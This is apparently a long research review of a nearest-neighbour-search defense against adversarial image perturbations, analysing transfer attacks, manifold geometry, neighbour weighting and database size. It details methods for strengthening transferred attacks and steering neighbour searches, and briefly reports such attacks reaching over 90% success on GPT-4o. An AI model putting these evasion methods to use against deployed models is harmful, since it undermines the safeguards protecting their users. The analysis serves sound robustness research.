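Ten steps of PGD were few even for the time. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) had already used up to 2,000 against its own networks. But extra steps matter most when the attacker can compute the attack on the target itself. A transferred attack can fit too closely to the source model, the network used to make it. In the 2026 benchmark, a plain ten-step attack succeeded 27.7% of the time on average, slightly less often than a single-step attack (30.3%).

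Attacks have improved since 2019 mostly through better ways of computing each step. The benchmark used 1,000 pictures, a ResNet-50 as the source, a limit of 16/255 on the change in each value, and ten steps for untargeted attacks. Adding momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous ones, raised average success from 27.7% to 38.3%. OPS, which combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the picture, reached 91.2%. These averages cover 13 networks and defenses, including the source. Against DiffPure alone, success rose from 8.7% for the plain attack to 88.9% for OPS.

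In 2019, black-box PGD reduced the neighbour search's accuracy from 68.1% to 58.7%, a relative loss of 14%. DiffPure, which also replaces the suspect picture with something closer to a natural photograph, looked similarly strong against the plain attack but failed against a better one. The neighbour search's accuracy would probably fall below 58.7% under a better attack too, but the benchmark doesn't show how far because none of the five defenses it includes is a neighbour search.

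One of the 2019 baselines also looks odd next to the benchmark. Plain PGD computed on ResNet-18 left the undefended ResNet-50 with 4.6% accuracy, overturning about 94% of its correct predictions. In the benchmark, the plain attack fooled three other convolutional networks only 18% to 37% of the time, even though its limit allowed changes up to roughly twice as large. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 belong to the same family, and the benchmark may have used more robust versions of its networks, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

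Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes of up to 16/255 can spoil a picture for many networks at once, without exploiting any weakness they share. They recommend a limit of 4/255, about half the average change that the 2019 experiments allowed. At that limit, most targeted attacks had almost no success.

Even so, their own untargeted attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at that limit, against defenses that clean up images by filtering, compression or diffusion. The attack is ordinary PGD, except that they computed the gradients through one such defense and averaged them over its random choices. The resulting images then worked against other defenses of the same general kind. The source and target defenses shared a classifier, as in the 2019 gray-box setting, but unlike the 2019 attacker, this one expects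 some sort of clean-up.

Another gap in the 2019 protocol is that it computed every attack in the main results on an ordinary network rather than a defended one. Kannan and colleagues had already computed an attack on a network trained with logit pairing and used it to cut the black-box accuracy of ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%. They recommended defended sources for future black-box tests. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that a defended source improved attack results against defended targets by only 1.71 points on average across all the attacks it tried on ImageNet. The improvement was large, however, for the four strongest attacks, including OPS.

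An attacker can also use several source models at once. In the benchmark, going from one source to four raised the momentum attack's success rate from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin, a transformer that was not one of the sources, but only from 13.3% to 20.6% against DiffPure. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that success keeps rising as attackers add more sources, and reported a rate of over 90% on GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model whose internals the researchers could not see.

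The newest work addresses the assumption that perturbations push pictures off the image manifold. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) argue in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* that the off-manifold part of a perturbation fails to transfer, so an attacker should suppress it. Before computing each gradient, they remove unnatural detail from the altered picture, for example by resizing it or passing it through a denoising network or diffusion model. Changes that would not survive this step contribute little to the loss, so the attack comes to rely on changes that would survive it.

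Their method improved the transfer of ten existing attacks and moved the target networks' features further from those of the clean picture. Compared with a strong existing combination of attacks, the shift was 33% larger on convolutional networks and about twice as large on transformers. This is worrying for a neighbour search, which chooses its photographs by those features. A larger shift alone does not show that the search would return the wrong kind of photograph, and operations such as resizing are only a rough stand-in for the manifold. But the method weakens the part of the perturbation that the defense relies on removing, and an attacker could use it without knowing that a neighbour search exists.

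## Why would the neighbours of a perturbed image still point to the right class?

Dubey and colleagues' explanation is that the perturbation pushes the image off the manifold of natural photographs, and the search brings it back. There are other possible explanations. Because the attack targets the classifier's output, it may change the features used for the search much less than it changes the answer. Or the attack may bring in some bad neighbours, and the rest of the 50 neighbours outvote them. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different weaknesses. If the defense works by undoing changes that leave the manifold, an attack that stays close to the manifold should weaken it greatly. Such an attack should matter less if the defense works for some other reason.

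### How far the neighbours can move

Dubey and colleagues give no limit on how much a perturbation can change the list of neighbours, but one follows from elementary geometry. Let z be the features of the original image, z′ those of the perturbed image, and r the distance between z and z′. Let d be the distance from z to its K-th nearest image in the database.

1. The K original neighbours lie within d of z, so they lie within d + r of z′.
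2. At least K photographs therefore lie within d + r of z′, so the K photographs nearest to z′ must all lie within that distance.
3. The distance from z′ back to z is r, so all the new neighbours lie within d + 2r of z.

Steps 1 and 3 both use the triangle inequality: no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. Some invented values show how the radius d + 2r behaves:

| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
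|---|---|---|
| d = 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| d = 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A denser database reduces d but not r, the distance the attack moves the features. Halving d shrinks the radius by a third when r is 0.1, but only by a seventh when r is 0.5.

With 50 equal votes, the right class is certain to keep its majority if the ball of radius d + 2r contains fewer than 25 photographs that ResNet-50 assigns to other classes. A real ball may well contain more. The right class will then usually still win if most of the photographs in the ball belong to it, but an attacker who can choose the direction of the shift may find a part of the ball where photographs from other classes are concentrated.

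The bound describes the worst case. In the best case, the features of all photographs lie on a flat surface, and the attack moves z a distance r away from it at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to every stored photograph then grows by the same amount, r². Their order does not change, so the search returns the same 50 photographs however large r is. This is the ideal form of the manifold explanation, which depends on the direction of the shift, while the explanation from the attack's aim depends on its length. Averaging determines how many wrong photographs the vote can tolerate.

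### Do perturbations leave the manifold?

The most direct evidence comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They built a dataset with an exactly known manifold by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They attacked a classifier with PGD and then searched for the transformed letter closest to each adversarial image. The closest letter was almost always the original picture, so the attack had moved the image off the manifold almost at a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, approximating the manifold near each picture by the flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours.

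This supports the idea that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but it is weaker evidence about whether a defender can reverse them. On the letters, Stutz and colleagues fixed the font and class at their true values during the projection, which a defender could not do. The right angle is also unsurprising, because even a random change to a 784-pixel EMNIST picture would be nearly perpendicular to a 50-dimensional surface. On average, only about 6% of the change's squared length would lie along the surface, so the changed picture's distance from it would be about 97% of the change's full length.

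Salvatore and colleagues recently measured how widely images off the manifold can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to one class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary ResNet-50, these images varied along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. They argue that a set this large comes close to every picture, so a small change to any picture of a dog can produce an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. A database of real photographs contains almost none of these images, which is some evidence for the manifold explanation.

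However, the defense chooses photographs by their features, and features have a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the experiment with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same feature space. They adjusted noise until its similarity to a caption reached 0.6, about twice the usual value for a real photograph and a vague caption. These images varied along more than 135,000 directions. This suggests that a picture can have the features of a bedroom without looking like a photograph of anything, and that a search based on such features would return bedrooms. However, the experiment compared images with captions rather than with stored photographs.

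A perturbation that leaves the manifold in pixel space can also move along it in feature space. In the gray-box experiments, ResNet-50's prediction depends on the image only through the output of conv_5_1, the layer the defense also uses. The attack nearly always changes the prediction, so it must change that output in a way that affects the later layers. The search is largely unaffected only if pooling and PCA remove this change or if the change barely alters the ranking of photographs. PCA may remove some of it, because PCA keeps the directions in which ordinary images vary most, and the attack may change the features in other directions.

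Evidence from a related defense, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, gives reason to doubt that cleaning brings a perturbed picture back towards its original. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that cleaning increased the average distance between small CIFAR-10 pictures and their originals from 1.08 to 3.64, largely because the model adds random noise of its own. When Liu and Wei kept this noise fixed, however, slightly different versions of a picture came out closer together, and their typical distance from the centre of the group fell from about 1.00 to 0.24. This compression predicted how much robustness remained once randomness no longer hindered the attacker.

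Neighbour search also compresses, since many slightly different pictures lead to the same 50 photographs. It can therefore work without recovering anything close to the original. Liu and Wei's account still retains part of the manifold explanation, because the diffusion models compressed changes that moved an image off the manifold and largely preserved changes along it.

### Adversarial images on the manifold

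Projecting an adversarial image back onto the manifold doesn't help if the image never left it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, describes such a case. The data were random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet PGD, restricted to moving along the sphere, found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

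They also proved a limit for any classifier on these data. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1% and n = 500, that is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. In this setting, increasing the average distance beyond this limit requires a lower error rate.

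Looking up real examples would not help here. A typical point on the outer sphere is about 1.84 (1.3 × √2) from other random points on that sphere, but only about 1.64 (√(1 + 1.3²)) from points on the inner one. Any feasible database would therefore return inner-sphere neighbours for an outer-sphere point, and the vote would be wrong even without an attack.

The geometry of photographs is probably less of a problem than that of these spheres. Gilmer and colleagues' attack stopped finding mistakes when they used fewer than 100 dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues estimate that real images have only about 20 dimensions by one method and 45 by another. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical mistakes that covered 1% of the pictures and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had mistakes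 at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than the geometry required. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the sphere result likely does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Adversarial images on the manifold do exist for more realistic data. Stutz and colleagues trained a generator for each class and altered its inputs instead of the pixels. This produced plausible pictures that the classifier got wrong, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalization errors, which more training data reduces. A neighbour search might still classify such a picture correctly if ResNet-50 does better on similar photographs, but projection would not be the reason.

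### Perturbations that carry real information

In the manifold explanation, a perturbation is foreign to photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it often consists of patterns that real photographs contain. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is "non-robust" if an attacker can bring that average down to zero or below by changing each picture slightly. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such features because they help it classify unaltered pictures.

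To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training picture until a standard network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled it with that class. A dog with a faint perturbation might thus become a training example of a cat. To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
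|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog might become a cat, so the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The networks still did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help identify the target class in real pictures.

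This is a problem for a neighbour search, because if a perturbation gives a picture of a dog some real but faint properties of a cat, and the search features record them, the nearest photographs may be cats. It also helps explain why attacks computed on ResNet-18 fool ResNet-50, since both networks probably learned many of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the most vulnerable to attacks transferred from the network used to make those pictures.

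Not all adversarial images work this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots in one network's weights without adding or removing predictive features. Exploiting a blind spot in the last few layers of ResNet-50 would change its answer without affecting the search. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, because a network should be able to learn good general representations from them if they are as useful as natural ones. Even if these features help only with ordinary classification, the objection to the manifold explanation still holds, because the search features come from an ordinary classifier.

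### How many photographs a guarantee would take

Neighbour search does have a theoretical guarantee. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a separate manifold. Let G be the smallest distance between two of these manifolds, ε the largest change the attacker can make, and δ the largest distance from any point on a manifold to the nearest stored example of its class. They prove that classifying by the single nearest neighbour always gives the right answer if

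δ + 2ε ≤ G

This is the d + 2r bound with δ in place of d and ε in place of r. The ball must be too small to reach another class. An idealized form of adversarial training, which guarantees correct answers only within a fixed distance of each training example, needs δ to be half as large. In one of the paper's constructions, it therefore needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples, where k is the dimension of the manifolds. For k = 20, that is a factor of 1,024.

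The guarantee is unattainable for photographs because it requires too many examples. Covering a k-dimensional cube of side s with a regular grid takes (s√k / 2δ)^k points. With k = 20, s = 1 and δ = 0.5, the grid has about 10 trillion points, 200 times as many as the largest database of Dubey and colleagues. Halving δ multiplies the number by about a million. If the features of photographs also varied in 20 dimensions, then by the same scaling a database ten times larger would reduce d by only about 11%.

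The theorem covers every possible picture, whereas the experiments measure accuracy on typical ones, so a much smaller database can still be useful. But the theorem's assumptions are more favourable than real conditions. It measures distance between the inputs themselves, where the attacker's limit applies directly, while in a learned feature space a small change in pixels can produce a large r. It also assumes every stored label is correct, but ResNet-50 misclassifies roughly a quarter of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

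### Attacks that miss the searched features

An experiment directly supports the explanation based on the attack's aim. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) attached a simple linear classifier to each layer of a ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and attacked the network's final output on CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell sharply at the last few layers but only slightly at the earlier ones, where the features still indicated the original class. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only at the very end of the network.

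Another experiment targeted individual layers. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero, while accuracy at distant layers fell much less. Attacks on early, middle and late layers each did most of their damage in that part of the network. The early features therefore had no special resistance and survived the usual attack only because it did not target them.

The layer experiments of Dubey and colleagues fit this pattern. They searched the database of 1 billion hashtag-selected photographs with features from each of four layers, from conv_2_3 to conv_5_1, at increasing perturbation sizes. Under both gray-box and black-box attacks, later layers generally gave higher accuracy, but accuracy with earlier layers fell less as the perturbation grew. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the sizes of the differences can only be estimated.

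Dubey and colleagues suggest that a perturbation changes early features only slightly, which would make r in the bound small. But early features also respond to differences unrelated to content. Two photographs with similar colours and textures may be close together in these features even if one shows a dog and the other a rug, so the ball around a picture contains many wrong classes even before an attack. Dubey and colleagues chose conv_5_1 for the main experiments because of its higher accuracy.

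The comparison between layers does not isolate the effect of depth, because the earlier layers kept a coarse grid of positions and PCA compressed their features more heavily. A search that starts with low accuracy can also lose fewer points.

The 12.5-point difference between gray-box and black-box accuracy is better evidence. The neighbour search does worse against the attack computed on ResNet-50, whose gradients pass through the layer that supplies the search features. If only the distance the image had moved off the manifold in pixels mattered, the search should do about equally well against two attacks of the same size. The gap is smaller with the other databases, at 6.4 points for the 50-billion collection and 2.6 for the ImageNet training set, but it is in the same direction.

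### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose each of 50 neighbours independently has a 60% chance of pointing to the right class. The chance that more than half of them do is then about 90%, but it falls to about 6% if each neighbour has only a 40% chance. Averaging strengthens whatever tendency the neighbours already have, so it can outweigh a few wrong ones but cannot correct a search that mostly returns the wrong class. Real neighbours are also not independent, because a single shift in the features affects all of them.

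An attacker can change the answer only by changing which photographs the search returns, so averaging also cannot explain the accuracy the defense loses under attack. Averaging probably reduces that loss, but the defense still depends on search features that are robust to the attack.

### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence suggests that the defense works mainly because of what the attack targets. This explains the difference between gray-box and black-box accuracy, the pattern across layers and the weak protection that Dubey and colleagues found against attacks aimed at the features. The manifold explanation is probably true of pixels, where ordinary perturbations do move an image out of the set of natural photographs, but nobody has shown that it holds for the 256 numbers that the search uses.

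An experiment could settle much of this by keeping the database and the perturbation size fixed and changing only the perturbation's aim. The experimenters would perturb one set of pictures with an attack on the final output, another with an attack that pushes the conv_5_1 features as far as possible from their original values, and a third with random noise. For each picture, they would record r, d, and how much of the feature shift lies along the surface through the nearby photographs. If the attack's aim matters most, accuracy should fall as r grows relative to d. If the manifold explanation is right, a large shift away from the surface should lower accuracy only a little, while a much smaller shift along it should lower accuracy a lot. Repeating the test with one neighbour instead of 50 would show how much averaging contributes.

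A simpler version would change only the network that supplies the search features. Dubey and colleagues propose making that network less similar to the classifier. If accuracy under the same gray-box attack rose well above 46.2% while clean accuracy stayed the same, the manifold could not explain the improvement, because the adversarial images would be as far from it as before.

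## How should the neighbours' predictions be weighted, and how many should be used?

Some of the 50 photographs that the search returns belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Dubey and colleagues call these neighbours "spurious". In their example, the fourth-nearest photograph in YFCC-100M to an image with a perturbation size of 0.04 fits no class. ResNet-50 must still divide its probabilities among the 1,000 classes for such a photograph, and it spreads them widely. A defender can therefore reduce the influence of spurious neighbours by giving widely spread predictions less weight in the average.

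### Three weighting schemes

Uniform weighting ignores the problem and gives every neighbour a weight of 1/K. The other two schemes compute a weight w from the neighbour's own softmax vector. Entropy-based weighting uses

w = |log C + Σ s_c log s_c|

where C is the number of classes, s_c is the probability of class c, and the logarithm is natural. The sum is the negative of the vector's entropy, a measure of spread. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and log C when every class has an equal share, so the weight is highest for a certain prediction and zero for a blind guess.

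Diversity-based weighting looks at how far the top class is ahead of the next M classes. With the probabilities sorted from largest to smallest as ŝ₁, ŝ₂ and so on, the weight is

w = (ŝ₁ − ŝ₂)^P + (ŝ₁ − ŝ₃)^P + … + (ŝ₁ − ŝ_(M+1))^P

Dubey and colleagues chose M = 20 and P = 3 by cross-validation, which means trying values on held-out data. Cubing the leads makes small ones count for very little. With 1,000 classes and 50 neighbours, the weights come out like this:

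| ResNet-50's prediction for the neighbour | Uniform | Entropy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the probability on one class | 0.02 | 6.91 | 20 |
| Half on each of two classes | 0.02 | 6.21 | 2.375 |
| A tenth on each of ten classes | 0.02 | 4.61 | 0.011 |
| Equal shares for all 1,000 classes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy weighting reduces the influence of uncertain predictions surprisingly little. A neighbour whose predicted probability is split evenly across ten classes is probably spurious, but it still gets two-thirds of the weight of a neighbour classified with certainty. Diversity weighting gives the uncertain neighbour almost no weight.

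The schemes can also predict different classes. Suppose the search returns four neighbours. ResNet-50 gives the first a probability of 1 for dog, and it splits each of the other three evenly between cat and a third class that differs for each neighbour. With uniform weights, the average is 0.375 for cat and 0.25 for dog. With entropy weights, cat's total is 3 × 6.21 × 0.5 = 9.3 and dog's is 6.91, so the prediction is still cat. With diversity weights, cat's total is 3 × 2.375 × 0.5 = 3.6 and dog's is 20, so the prediction changes to dog. Cat would need 17 of these evenly split neighbours to exceed dog's total.

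This helps if the half-cats are spurious but hurts if they are awkward photographs of real cats. The formula also ignores how closely related the classes are. A photograph that ResNet-50 splits evenly between golden retriever and Labrador gets the same weight, 2.375, as one split between a cat and a teapot, even though the first is certainly a dog.

### What the weights add

Dubey and colleagues compared the three schemes in their main experiment. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

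| Database | Setting | Uniform | Entropy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, chosen by hashtag | Clean | 65.9 | 66.4 | 68.1 |
| | Gray-box | 41.5 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| | Black-box | 56.8 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| 50 billion, chosen at random | Clean | 63.2 | 64.4 | 67.6 |
| | Gray-box | 39.5 | 41.1 | 42.7 |
| | Black-box | 44.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet training set | Clean | 47.2 | 46.9 | 47.1 |
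| | Gray-box | 28.5 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| | Black-box | 31.1 | 31.2 | 31.2 |

Diversity weighting is the best scheme in every row for the two web databases, but most of the defense's effect doesn't depend on it. In the gray-box setting with 1 billion photographs, uniform weighting raises accuracy from 3.8% to 41.5%, and diversity weighting adds 4.7 points, about a ninth of the total recovery. Without those points, the neighbour search would fall about four points behind the crop ensemble instead of narrowly beating it.

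With the ImageNet training set, the weighting schemes barely differ. This fits the idea that the weights work by suppressing spurious neighbours, since every ImageNet photograph belongs to one of the classes. ResNet-50 was also trained on these photographs, so it is probably confident about nearly all of them, which would make the weights almost equal. On clean images, diversity weighting helps the random collection twice as much as the hashtag collection (4.4 points against 2.2), as expected if random photographs are more often spurious. In the gray-box setting, however, it helps the random collection less (3.2 against 4.7), so spurious neighbours may not fully explain the gains.

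The comparison between the two confidence-based schemes was slightly uneven, because the diversity formula had two tuned settings and the entropy formula had none. Raising the entropy weights to a power would make them harsher too, and at about the 20th power they would penalize an evenly split neighbour as heavily as the diversity weights do. Dubey and colleagues report no such variant, so their results favour harsh weights over lenient ones but don't show that the diversity formula has any other advantage.

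### Averaging probabilities or counting votes

A defender could also count one vote for each neighbour's top class instead of averaging the softmax vectors. Suppose ResNet-50 gives each of two neighbours a probability of 0.55 for Labrador and 0.45 for golden retriever, and gives a third 0.95 for golden retriever. Labrador wins the vote by two to one, even though golden retriever has the higher average probability, at 0.62.

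Dubey and colleagues compare averaging with voting in the supplement to their paper. With diversity weighting and 1 billion photographs, averaging scores 46.2% in the gray-box setting and voting scores 43.7%. Averaging scores higher in all six comparisons that combine diversity weights with a web database, by 0.8 to 2.7 points.

With uniform weights, voting is instead better than averaging in eight of nine comparisons, though usually by less than a point (41.8% against 41.5% in the gray-box setting with 1 billion photographs). The benefit of diversity weights therefore depends on how the defender combines the predictions. In the same setting, switching from uniform to diversity weights gains 4.7 points with averaging but only 1.9 with voting.

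*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) finds a similar advantage for averaging in groups of separately trained models. With three models, robustness was 2% lower with simple voting than with averaging, and 1% lower with votes weighted by confidence. The comparison is loose because these models all classify the suspect image itself, so the attacker can influence their confidence directly.

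### How many neighbours

Dubey and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, K, in the black-box setting, using diversity weights and hashtag-selected databases of 100 million and 1 billion photographs. Accuracy rose with K for both databases and levelled off at about K = 50, the value they then used throughout. Their graphs for the FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks end near K = 60, so they give little evidence about larger values. Storage would not prevent a larger K, because fetching 500 softmax vectors means reading only about 2 megabytes.

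Theory suggests that 50 neighbours may be far too few against an attacker who looks for weak spots in the database. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied a majority vote between two classes in regions where nearby examples can belong to either. They proved that if the number of neighbours, K, stays fixed while the database grows, the change an attacker needs to flip the answer shrinks towards zero, even though accuracy on ordinary inputs can stay high.

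This happens because, even where most stored examples carry the right label, a few groups of 50 neighbours have a wrong majority by chance. An ordinary picture rarely has such a group as its nearest neighbours, but an attacker can search for one, and in a denser database the nearest one is closer.

The remedy is to make K so large that every group of K neighbours is representative. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that a K of the order of √(d·n·log n) is enough, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of stored examples. For 256 features and 1 billion photographs, that is about 2.3 million neighbours, ignoring the theorem's constants. They consider values of this order too high for practical use, and whether K has to be this large remains an open question. They instead propose deleting stored examples that lie close to examples of the other class, and then using a single neighbour.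 Dubey and colleagues did not test this method because it does not scale to web-sized databases.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, also find that an attack calls for wider neighbourhoods, though for a different kind of classifier. Theirs divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial to the labels in each. In the simplest case, the best cell width is of the order of the larger of two quantities,

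n^(−1/(2β+d)) and r^(1/(β+1))

where r is the largest change the attacker can make and β measures how smoothly the class probabilities vary. For β = 1 and r = 0.01, the second quantity is 0.1, ten times the attacker's reach. More data shrinks only the first quantity, so beyond some point the cells should stop shrinking and simply hold more examples.

If the same holds for neighbour search, K should eventually grow in proportion to the database. A defender who needs 50 neighbours among 100 million photographs would then need 500 among 1 billion. The 2019 graph shows accuracy levelling off at about the same K for both sizes, but only under attacks that don't account for the search, while both theories concern the worst possible attack. The theories also don't describe this defense exactly, since it has 1,000 classes and averages probabilities.

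### Weighting by closeness

The schemes of Dubey and colleagues treat the nearest photograph and the 50th alike if ResNet-50 is equally sure of both. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, tested weights that depend on closeness instead. They stored the features and correct labels of the ImageNet training photographs and classified clean test images by their neighbours' labels. The features came from networks such as DinoV2, which learned from unlabelled images. They compared four rules:

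- Plurality voting gives every neighbour the same weight.
- Distance voting uses exp(−dist), where dist is the cosine distance between the two images' features.
- Softmax voting sharpens this to roughly exp(−dist/0.07), the same form as the weights in Orhan's cache.
- Rank voting uses 1/(2 + rank), so the nearest neighbour gets 1/3 and the 50th gets 1/52.

The largest DinoV2 model they tested gave these accuracies, in per cent:

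| Rule | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 83.2 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| Distance | 83.3 | 82.2 | 81.5 |
| Softmax | 83.5 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
| Rank | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 |

The first three rules get worse as K grows, because more distant neighbours are less often of the right class and these rules give them too much weight. Rank voting's accuracy stays almost level, peaking at 83.6% and falling slightly by K = 100. With features from the larger of two CLIP models, it reaches 79.7% at K = 30 and stays there. Rank voting gives neighbours 51 to 100 only 18% of the total weight, compared with half under plurality voting.

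Geirhos and colleagues also reduced the weight of stored photographs that had contributed to wrong decisions. To count these mistakes, they classified each training photograph by its neighbours in the training set. They multiplied the weight of a photograph with v mistakes by 1.75/(1 + v) and left the weight unchanged if it had none. This raised the best accuracy of rank voting from 83.6% to 84.1%. Diversity weighting gives more weight to photographs that ResNet-50 classifies confidently, even when it is wrong. Counting mistakes might help correct this, but it requires correct labels, which most web photographs lack.

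Their most accurate method was to give Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles both text and images, the test image along with its 50 neighbours and their labels, and ask it to label the test image. This scored 88.5%, compared with 69.6% without the neighbours. If this were used as a defense, an attacker could target Gemini directly, because the suspect image is part of its input.

Geirhos and colleagues tested no attacks, so their results don't show which rule is most robust. Weighting by closeness has the obvious weakness that an attacker needs to control fewer neighbours. With 50 neighbours and rank voting, the nearest nine hold just over half the weight, so an attacker who controls those nine decides the answer, whereas a majority under plurality voting requires 26.

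### Do confident neighbours help an attacker?

Confidence is a risky guide when it comes from the suspect picture, because an attacker can raise it. Wu, Jang and colleagues proved in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) that adversarial training limits this. If a network's average loss under the worst allowed attack is at most ε, then the share of pictures on which an allowed attack can cause a wrong prediction with confidence p or more is at most ε / −log(1 − p). Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 halves the limit. In their CIFAR-10 tests, which used attacks designed to produce confident mistakes, confidence separated right from wrong predictions well for small changes to the picture but not for changes approaching 0.03 per value.

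The neighbour search avoids this problem because it takes confidence only from stored photographs. An attacker can still steer the search towards photographs of the wrong class that ResNet-50 is sure about. *ASK* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can steer a neighbour search even without knowing K, the number of neighbours used. The attack moves a picture's features away from the nearest examples of its own class and towards those of other classes. In one example from CIFAR-10, it changed the class of four of a truck's five nearest neighbours, even though the network had been adversarially trained.

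Neither direct test of the defense compares the weighting schemes under a defense-aware attack, so the answer has to come from reasoning. Dubey and colleagues used only diversity weights in their defense-aware experiments. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, rebuilt the defense for handwritten digits with K = 50 and used only uniform weights.

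When one class leads and the rest of the probability is spread thinly, the diversity weight is roughly 20 times the cube of the top probability. Suppose the right-class neighbours have a top probability of 0.6 and the wrong-class neighbours, all of one class, have 0.95. To change the answer, the attacker must bring in 20 wrong neighbours out of 50 with uniform weights, but only 7 with diversity weights. If the two probabilities are swapped, diversity weights raise the number needed from 31 to 44.

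Which case is more common probably depends on the attacker. A small perturbation is likely to move a picture only as far as the border between two classes. ResNet-50's predictions for many of the photographs there have low confidence, so the remaining right-class neighbours could carry more weight than the wrong-class ones. An attacker who knows the weighting formula would instead aim for the wrong-class photographs within reach that have the most confident predictions.

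It is unclear how much effort that would take the attacker. Sitawarin and Wagner measured something related on Deep kNN, an earlier defense by Papernot and McDaniel that searches for neighbours at several layers of a network. On digits, the average length of the perturbation was 1.75 when the attack only had to cause a wrong answer, 3.39 when about 98% of the neighbours had to belong to the wrong class, and 4.03 when all of them did. Making nearly all the neighbours belong to the wrong class took a perturbation about twice as long. A scheme that lets seven confident neighbours outvote 43 others could let an attacker succeed without much of that increase.

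A defender might trust agreement among the neighbours instead of their individual confidence. Deep kNN does this with a credibility score, which is low when many neighbours disagree with the majority. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner rejected every digit with a score below 0.1. Although the attack did not try to raise the score, 28% of their adversarial digits still passed when it could change each pixel value by up to 0.2, and 43% passed at a limit of 0.3. The threshold also lowered clean accuracy from 98.8% to 91.2%.

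The 2019 attack on the search features does not use the weights, so Dubey and colleagues could have first tested all three weighting schemes on the same adversarial images with little extra work. A harder test would build the weights into the attack, so that it pulls the picture towards the wrong-class photographs that carry the most weight.

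## How large must the database be, and what should be in it?

In the gray-box setting, changing the weighting scheme moved accuracy by at most 4.7 points, while changing the database moved it by up to 17.6. These are the results of Dubey and colleagues for each database, with diversity weights, 50 neighbours and a perturbation size of 0.06:

| Database | Photographs | Clean | Gray-box | Black-box |
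|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training set | 1.28 million | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| YFCC-100M | 100 million | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| Social media, chosen by hashtag | 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| Social media, chosen at random | 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

### What each doubling adds

Dubey and colleagues also varied the size of the hashtag-selected collection on its own. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of photographs N:

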